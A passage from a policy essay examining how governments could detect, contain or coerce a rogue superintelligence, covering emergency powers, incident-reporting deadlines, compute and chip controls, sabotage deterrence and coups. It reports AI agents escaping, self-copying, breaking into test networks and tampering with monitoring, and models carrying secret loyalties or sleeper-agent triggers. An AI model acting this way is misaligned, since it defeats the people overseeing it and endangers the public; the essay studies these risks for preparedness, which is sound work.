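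The exercise also can't show whether any response would have worked, because the researchers wrote both turns in advance and no AI reacted to what the players did. Four sessions are too few to predict what a real committee would choose, and one session included only one current or former official. RAND invited many participants because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so they may have taken the threat more seriously than most officials would.

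The exercise is better evidence about what governments haven't worked out. Experienced officials couldn't say which machines the government could switch off, and that finding doesn't depend on having a representative sample. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario with some of the missing capabilities in place, to see which help.

### When does an incident become an emergency?

The Robot Insurgency scenario provided its players with a committee meeting, but in a real incident somebody would first have to decide to call one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks differ on when to raise the alarm. Detection depends mostly on developers' own monitoring and on tests before release,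 but a model may behave differently once people are using it.

Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on its signs. They also want developers to write procedures for escalating an incident and practise them regularly. They recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers at AI companies and keep track of computing resources.

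Agreeing on a definition of loss of control is hard. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions in use. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts any AI that "pursues goals that are different from those intended". That would include the agent that ignored a coin and went to its old spot, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A government would have emergencies all the time under the first definition but might recognise one too late under the second.

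Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls below the economic threshold that American agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Emergency plans matter most for bounded loss of control, but officials may not know in the first few hours which kind they are facing, since an AI that has just copied itself to one outside server has done almost no economic harm.

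Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Stix and colleagues want an AI to have access only to what it needs. Suppose a power station uses an AI to order spare parts. The AI needs access to the stock list and the ability to draft orders, but it doesn't need access to the turbine controls, and a person can approve any large purchase. Stix and colleagues still expect competition to push companies and governments to give AI more access. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which one misaligned or merely faulty system could cause a loss of control. People would then have to prevent such a loss indefinitely.

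Clear thresholds would let the committee meet sooner, and limits on access would leave it with fewer machines to disconnect. Even with both proposals in place, the committee would still have to work out who was behind an attack.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a selfish reason to prepare. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, because people are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated. A country that gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents ends up behind one that gains 80 and loses 10. Governments reluctant to pay for resilience as a safety measure might pay for it to compete. Frequent small accidents would also give emergency services practice, though not against an AI that was trying to hide.

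### Britain's plans

The British security minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in a February 2026 written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government keeps an AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. The public National Risk Register treated AI as a "chronic risk", a category for problems that build up over years. A July 2026 update to that register added cyberattacks on water and police systems and on digital infrastructure, as well as a mass computer failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

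Listing a risk in a register does not show that the government has a plan for responding to it. An MP asked what mechanisms were in place to coordinate preparation across government for loss of control of AI. In his March reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan described research at AISI and up to £27 million for projects on alignment, but named no mechanism. The government might have a classified plan, and it would have reasons not to publish the details.

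Officials could at least use an existing crisis organisation. The UK government's *The Amber Book* (2025) sets out who does what in any national emergency. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a single directorate now handles long-term preparation and immediate response, and each risk has a lead department. During storms in January 2026, the Cabinet Office sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people. The government has also held its largest ever pandemic exercise, and it could hold a similar exercise for a rogue AI.

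But a country can prepare for the wrong version of a disaster, as Britain did before Covid-19, when its worst-case pandemic scenario assumed influenza. A plan for a mass computer failure could mislead officials in a similar way, because an AI could notice the repair teams and change its behaviour, while a faulty update can't. The lead department system might also struggle with an AI that attacked hospitals, banks and the army on the same day.

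Others have found gaps in the government's powers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in a September 2025 report on AI security incidents that the government lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. In February 2026 it published a study of how the government could govern loss of control. *Guardrails for growth*, published by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists ten gaps, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt the deployment of an AI model. AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

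In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised in October to "use every power at our disposal" and to legislate where necessary. He was by then Britain's first AI minister with a seat at the cabinet table. He compared AI to the early factories, where laws to protect children achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Emergency powers have the same weakness, since an order to shut down every infected data centre is useless without people who can find those centres.

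### Plans in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to add AI to their existing procedures for cyber incidents. That would help with a hacked or faulty AI system, but those procedures assume that responders can trust their own computers.

AI companies have also been holding exercises. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and don't treat any of them as inevitable. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. But the planning she describes focuses on educating members of Congress, which wouldn't help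 much with containing the AI.

Congress also has a bill that would require a kill switch on advanced AI. It has support from both parties and some of the industry, though Curi notes that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. The requirement would do little about models people have already downloaded, since users could remove the switch.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. This is close to the power the British committee found missing. But the Commission has no police or army, so it would rely on national governments to enter a building or cut off the electricity.

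China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI among the risks it covers. Chinese law also lets the authorities restrict communications in an area during a major security incident, if the central government approves. They showed their willingness to do this after riots in 2009, when they cut off internet access in most of Xinjiang, a region of about 20 million people, for around ten months.

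### What could ministers order today?

Britain's broadest emergency powers are in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which the government is reviewing. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting energy or communications, ministers can make emergency regulations without waiting for Parliament to vote. The regulations can let officials seize or destroy property, so ministers could probably use them to shut down a data centre.

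The Act also has limits. Ministers can use it only if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations also can't create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. A data centre's directors might risk that sentence rather than lose a large part of their business, and officials would then have to send someone to cut the power.

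It is harder to act before the danger is obvious. An AI that has escaped but done no visible harm may not look like a threat of serious damage, even though a shutdown is most likely to work at that stage. In 2026, members of both houses of Parliament proposed a power designed for AI. Computer Weekly reported that it would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a significant risk, including a superintelligent AI that could escape human oversight.

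The government opposed this "last-resort power" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*, 2026). The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models at home wouldn't stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligences built in America (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

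This is a good argument against relying on a British kill switch, but a weaker one against having it. Unlike blocking British users from a foreign model, shutting down a British data centre where a rogue AI is running would remove some of the computers the AI depends on, and no other government could legally order the shutdown.

The government has since moved some way towards the critics. In October it proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The bill already covered data centres, which a minister said was largely because of the cyber risks to them (Westminster Brief). But a foreign company could refuse an inspection, and Britain would then have to threaten something the company valued, such as its access to British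 customers.

Under the Communications Act of 1934, the American president can close radio stations in a national emergency, but can close wired communications only during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers disagree about how far the law covers the internet. It also isn't clear whether the country can be at war with an AI that belongs to no state. The players in RAND's exercise had a similar difficulty and asked for rules of engagement for this kind of opponent.

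Seizing a company's property without clear authority is risky. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. About eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. In an AI emergency, a company's managers and the officials sent to carry out a seizure would have to decide whether to obey long before a court could rule on the order. The officials would be more likely to act if Congress had already clearly authorized such orders.

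### A country that cut itself off

Iran shows how much a prepared government can do with its networks. In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, it cut more than 80 million people off from most of the global internet. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity falling to about 5% of normal within roughly a day. Most people stayed offline for about a week.

Egypt had needed only half an hour to disconnect from the internet in 2011. Iran took longer, partly because it had more operators to disconnect, but it did less damage to its own services. Iran had spent years building a domestic network, so many banks and government websites kept working inside the country.

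A government fighting a rogue AI could use the same method to stop copies of the AI from crossing the border. But copies already inside the country could still use the domestic network, so officials would have to search it or shut it down. Iran, like Egypt, also had few connections to the outside world, whereas the United States has thousands of separately run networks. A president would have to send orders to their operators over channels that the AI might have compromised.

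### How soon would a government find out?

All these powers depend on somebody telling the government in time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

| Event or deadline | Time |
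|---|---|
| An American nuclear plant must be able to alert state and local officials after declaring an emergency | 15 minutes |
| China's deadline for cyber incidents at critical infrastructure | 1 hour |
| OpenAI stopped its escaped agent after the September alert | About 2½ hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's test network | 15.4 hours (median) |
| California's deadline when people are in imminent danger | 24 hours |
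| The EU code of practice's deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's deadline | 72 hours |
| The EU code's deadline when a model copies out its own weights | 5 days |
| California's ordinary deadline | 15 days |

At its median speed, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into four networks like AISI's, one after another, within New York's 72-hour limit, and into 23 within California's 15-day limit. If an AI's copies doubled about every two hours and it could find enough servers, it could go from one copy to 1,024 in about 20 hours, less than a third of New York's limit.

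The deadlines are maximums, and a frightened company might call the government within minutes. Allowing 15 days also gives a company time to write a careful report, which a regulator can use to look for patterns and warn other developers. A report written after one hour may be mostly guesswork. But a company worried about its reputation, or about being forced to shut down its best product, has reasons to use all the time it gets.

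The deadlines also start only when the company learns of the incident. In July 2026, a service had already stopped working before OpenAI began its security response to the escape that reached Hugging Face. An AI that could tamper with its developer's monitoring could delay the report further. Britain's rules were still unclear after the escape. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents.

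Governments could set a short deadline for a telephone call and a longer one for the full report. American nuclear plants work roughly this way. Their operators can call quickly because a list specifies which readings trigger each of four classes of emergency, so they don't have to debate whether a leak is serious enough to report. AI developers would need a similar list, with triggers such as an unexplained transfer of model weights or an agent that keeps running after a stop order. They would also need a number to call that still worked if the AI had got into the telephone network.

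## Can governments keep control through the people and hardware that AI depends on?

A government's best chance to use coercion is before an AI escapes, when officials can threaten the people who run it instead of the AI. Its computers are in buildings that officials can find, and they use chips that only a few factories in the world can make. The claim that states are powerless against a superintelligence is therefore weakest while people are still building one.

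This advantage may not last. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. But a government that only wanted to slow AI down or require certain safety methods would need much the same controls, because it would also have to know who was training which systems.

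### Thresholds, monitored data centres and tracked chips

The plan that Barnett analyses has six parts:

- Governments ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation.
- Owners of AI chips move every cluster above a certain size into data centres that governments monitor.
- Monitoring devices check that nobody is using the chips for banned training or tampering with them.
- Governments track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centres receive them.
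- Governments restrict research that would undermine the ban, such as ways to train a powerful model with less computation.
- Countries inspect one another, so that each can be sure its rivals are complying.

People could keep using existing AI models. The plan focuses on training because training a model is much harder to hide than running one. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Eight chips use about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building.

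Governments could also make chips report where they are. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, propose measuring how long signals take to travel between a chip and several known places. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres from the server, because nothing travels faster than light. A superintelligence couldn't get around that limit, but somebody who extracted the key could answer from another place. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the method to be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Barnett would have chips stop working unless they could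 prove their location.

Inspections between rivals have worked before. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites even though neither trusted the other. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar for AI, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

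Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could make the plan much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | People find ways to cheat the monitors |
| Training thresholds | Training becomes more efficient; new kinds of AI need much less of it | People train one model across many small sites; limits on research fail | – |
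| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without people | – | – |
| Politics | – | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between the main powers change or break down | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |

Only four of the fifteen are reversible. Engineers can replace a monitor that somebody has learned to cheat, and a government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year. But nobody can undo the discovery of a more efficient way to train an AI.

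Governments start from a strong position on hardware because most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, and a few companies supply the most specialised chipmaking equipment. Barnett thinks officials could track new chips much more easily than those already sold. But in March 2026, US prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips to China. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that would be 50,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model by Barnett's figures. Governments also allow the hardware to spread. In May the United States cleared ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip.

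The training threshold has a worse problem, which is that researchers need less computation every year to reach the same level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, then at those rates a developer could train it in the same number of months with between about 1,700 and 33,000 of the same chips a year from now.

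| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency improves 3 times a year | Chips needed if it improves 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | Less than one |

If governments monitored only clusters of more than 1,000 chips, the ban would hold for about four years at the slow rate and about 13 months at the fast one. A single chip would be enough after ten and a half years at the slow rate, or just under three at the fast one. These figures extrapolate far beyond past trends, and a large model wouldn't fit in one chip's memory. But even at the slow rate, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover smaller clusters, which is why the plan also restricts research. Barnett thinks any restraint that had to last more than a few months would need some limits on research.

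Enforcing those limits would mean keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can meaningfully advance the most capable models, so rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. Tracking researchers would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would no longer need to recruit many people. AI companies are racing to automate this research.

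People could also get around the threshold by training one model across many small clusters, each below the legal limit. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the heavy traffic this training produces. A competent developer might disguise the traffic, and intelligence agencies would then have to find the sites in other ways.

### Proving that a file is gone

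Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be dangerous and deletes it on its government's orders, but a rival government wants proof. Inspectors can count missiles and watch engineers cut them up, but a model's weights can fit on a pocket-sized drive. Training also routinely produces many copies, because engineers save the model at intervals and spread it over many chips.

Complete logs of the training run couldn't rule out hidden copies of a model, because somebody might have read the weights from the hardware without the logs recording it. The developer could do this most easily. Nobody can reliably verify that every copy is gone, so even an honest government couldn't prove that it had deleted them all.

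Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of such models. Once somebody has trained one, governments have to monitor chips used to run models as well as those used to train them, including clusters of only a few chips. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights, it may be effectively impossible to stop them from running the model. If the model can also find its own servers, governments are left with the kinds of emergency shutdown that RAND found so destructive.

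A dangerous model would be easier to contain if it needed a large data centre to do harm, because officials could find the hardware even if many people had a copy of the model. Barnett makes a similar point about models that become dangerous only when they run for a long time on many chips. The main worry is a model that can help people build better AI, since it might make its successors cheaper to train.

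Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what abilities it will have. Barnett therefore concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, this argument could justify almost any restriction at almost any time, so it matters how burdensome the early steps would be. Most look modest: finding out where the chips are, paying for research on monitoring, requiring companies to report dangerous abilities, and talking to China.

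Barnett also recommends that governments discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. Officials could then watch the chips more easily, but a few companies would own more of them. The plan would rely on the government's ability to give those companies orders.

### Could a company outgrow its government?

Cotra thinks the leading AI company might become too powerful to take orders. The top companies have recently been only a few months apart, and customers can often replace one company's model with another's. A lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does most AI research. If research then goes ten times as fast, a three-month lead is worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. By the time the second company reached the leader's earlier level, the leader might have AI that neither its rivals' systems nor ordinary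 institutions could defend against.

The government might then have to use the leading company's AI to police that company. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

A government would have plenty of chances to interrupt this. The company's staff could report it, a power company could disconnect its data centres, and police could occupy its offices, at least until the company had working weapons. New weapons also need factories, which are hard to hide. Cotra's scenario therefore depends on the company's power growing faster than officials notice and react. Linch, a commenter on her essay, thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the companies first,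 which would bring its own risk of concentrated power.

Cotra suggests two rules. Companies would have to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, so that no company could secretly keep a much better one. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Someone outside the company would have to check that it follows both rules.

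Cotra points out that keeping several companies level with one another would make the race closer, leaving each company less time to make its AI safe, and that governments would struggle to arrange this anyway. A drawback of her first rule is that outsiders could misuse a model that the company would otherwise have kept in-house. The rule is still compatible with Barnett's plan, because a company can sell access to a model without handing over the weights.

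### A coup with fewer accomplices

Anyone who wants to seize a government has always needed other people's help. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president and sent tanks into the city, but an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems that seem to serve the public but secretly serve her. Or a few people could get sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

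AI systems wouldn't need the pay and social standing that Weber thought kept a ruler's staff loyal, and nobody would have to persuade them to fire on a crowd. They also wouldn't resign or leak plans to a newspaper, which human officials can do. If they could also do the country's work, a general strike would achieve little.

Secret loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of her engineers with AI systems that follow her instructions. She tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to her, and that model helps design later ones, including some that the army buys. Researchers have already trained small-scale "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular signal appears. Military testers would look for hidden loyalties, but they might miss them if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

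The plotters might not need to control the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out. All of this would require AI far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. The first two routes would also require governments and armies to put that AI in important posts.

They recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that outside experts audit models for secret loyalties. They also want AI companies to include rules against helping with coups in their contracts with governments. A powerful leader could try to remove such rules. In 2026, a dispute between the US government and an AI company tested how well contractual limits work.

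### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on the military's use of its Claude models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute. Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that weren't foreseen when existing laws were written.

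On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would shut it out of government work and label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers that could expose the military to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

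Anthropic refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

A state can have great power to hurt a company and still not get what it wants. Nearly all of Schelling's conditions for coercion were present in Anthropic's case. The government could find the company, knew what it valued and had made clear how it could avoid the punishment. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but the threat didn't change the company's position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

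Anthropic then sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the executive branch in San Francisco, finding that it had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then, officials had backed away from their claim that Anthropic could secretly interfere with models on military systems. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. A week later, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, though the administration was divided over Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

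The government did better in Washington, where Anthropic had challenged a parallel designation made under a different law. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability was itself a reason to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

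On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the government.

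The dispute is weak evidence about Cotra's scenario, because both sides took it to court and nobody doubted that the government had more force. It does show why competition between suppliers matters. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but a government facing a company with the only superintelligence would have none. Replacing Claude was still going to take time. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

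The government was also using its power to remove limits on AI. Barnett's plan needs officials who can make companies more cautious, but they can also punish a company for being more cautious than they would like. Hegseth's side of the argument has some force too, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. Cotra worries that private companies might acquire powers that belong to states. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

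The restrictions were also hard to enforce because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department was using Claude and had no technical means of stopping it. The rules against helping with coups that Davidson and colleagues recommend would therefore need more than a contract to enforce them.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government that restrains its own companies has to worry about foreign ones. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rival states will restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

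Suppose China learns that the United States is about to build a superintelligence. China would be in danger from the AI if the Americans lost control of it, and from the Americans if they kept control, so it has reason to wreck the project. The United States would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither should bother to start such a project.

Their responses escalate, starting with spying on developers' messages and phones. The next step is hidden sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. After that, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with malware, then bomb it, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think a country could not easily protect itself by building underground, which they estimate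 would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

They think states would have to work to keep the stand-off stable. States would have to explain in advance what they would attack and why, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They should also put large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that rivals don't attack data centres that only run chatbots. The inspectors could perhaps be AIs that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. The two sides might even build off-switches that they control jointly.

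Threatening to sabotage a government's AI training has one great advantage over threatening a rogue AI, because governments have cities, armies and economies to lose. But training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a victim might never realise that somebody had sabotaged one. Undetected sabotage is the least likely to provoke retaliation or start a war, but it is also the least useful for deterrence, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it. To deter the victim, the saboteur would need to find a private way to take credit.

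### Would anybody believe the threat?

Three RAND researchers criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restates their main objection, that the threat isn't credible, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland. And a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so each would have a reason to hurry.

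Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a saboteur needn't hit hundreds of targets. Only a few sites may be large enough to train the most advanced models, and malware can reach places that missiles can't. This answer will be weaker if the trend that worries Barnett continues and companies learn to train a frontier model across many small sites. There would then be more targets, and the threat of sabotage would be less believable.

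The objection about timing is harder to answer. A government would have to know when its rival was about to cross the line, and there is no agreement on where that line is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't reveal that the researchers inside have just found a much better training method.

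Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other almost to the point of paranoia. If each side had a 2% chance every year of attacking because it wrongly believed the other was about to succeed, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over ten years would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

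He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want to discourage conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

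Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country gets a sudden chance to dominate. If Cotra is right about how quickly a small lead could grow, a promise not to attack might last only until one side became frightened. Mazarr's plan also does less to prevent a country from losing control of its own AI, which could happen even if the country kept level with its rival.

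These proposals also require different kinds of data centre. Barnett wants chips in a small number of places that inspectors can visit. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay remote and exposed, so that the threat of sabotage remains credible. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening them to survive an attack. Following Mazarr's advice would make a government safer from foreign missiles, but it would also make it harder for that government to prove to China that it wasn't training a forbidden AI, or to shut down its own data centres if an AI in them turned against it.

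### Who would restrain the government?

Government control of a superintelligence could also be dangerous, because it could give the state too much power over everyone else. Democracies survive bad leaders because no leader can do much without courts, soldiers, officials and taxpayers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If a superintelligence could defeat any army and do any official's job, a leader who controlled it could ignore their refusal.

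This danger exists even if a democracy builds the AI first. Suppose an American defence laboratory builds it and the director decides to keep it. If the president orders troops to take the building, the AI can defeat them, and the director can ignore any law Congress passes. If the director hands the AI to the president instead, nobody can stop the president. Elections might continue, but only if whoever controls the AI allows them.

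Slower progress might avoid this. If many people and institutions had AI of about the same strength, and each new model was too weak to overpower all the older ones together, nobody would get a decisive lead. But widespread access makes misuse easier, and Barnett's plan would keep the hardware in few hands.

The other possibility is an AI that refuses to help anyone, including its builders, overthrow a democracy. Cotra's rule that models should obey the law is a step toward this. But an AI that nobody can talk out of protecting democracy would also be hard to correct if its makers had defined democracy badly. Someone also has to train the AI, so the public would need to inspect the training while the developer was still weak enough to be overruled.

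These arguments count more against a government project to build a superintelligence than against a ban. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already regulate a great many things and have banned dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. Nuclear treaties didn't make the countries that signed them totalitarian. Yudkowsky and Soares also want the ban to apply to governments, so no state would get the superintelligence that its citizens had reason to fear.

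This is a good reply as long as dangerous AI needs huge data centres, because inspectors would have little reason to bother anyone except the people who run them. But it leaves out the restrictions on research, which would limit what some scientists could study and publish. Those restrictions have a precedent too. American law has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret since 1946, no matter who comes up with it, and the United States has remained a democracy.

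But the page also says that in ten years people might be able to do serious AI development on an ordinary laptop, if research and chips keep improving. Under Barnett's faster estimate, this would happen much sooner. If governments waited until then to impose a ban, they would have to search people's homes to enforce it.

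## How likely are these scenarios?

A government would lose to a rogue superintelligence only if several things happened:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. It seeks power against its makers' wishes.
3. It escapes, or people give it wide access.
4. It gains the use of force, or disables the government's communications.
5. The government's response fails.

Readers can estimate the chance of the whole scenario by multiplying the chances of its five conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. The figures below are only illustrative, because nobody has measured these chances.

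| Chance of each condition | Chance of the whole scenario |
|---|---|
| 20% each | 0.03% |
| 50% each | 3% |
| 80% each | 33% |
| 90% each | 59% |
| 80% for the first four, 5% for the last | 2% |

Somebody who answers 80% each time ends up with about ten times the risk of somebody who answers 50%. Strong doubt about just one condition also lowers the result a great deal. A reader who accepts 80% for the first four conditions but thinks the government would almost certainly stop the AI ends up with a risk of only 2%.

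In 2022 Joe Carlsmith published a breakdown of this kind with six conditions, covering the period to 2070. He gave the conditions probabilities ranging from 40% to 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Why multiplying can mislead

Yudkowsky has warned that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, because they hesitate to give any step a chance near 100%. His example was a forecast from August 2015, in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination the following year. The stages depended on one another, since a candidate popular enough to survive the first few was likely to survive the rest.

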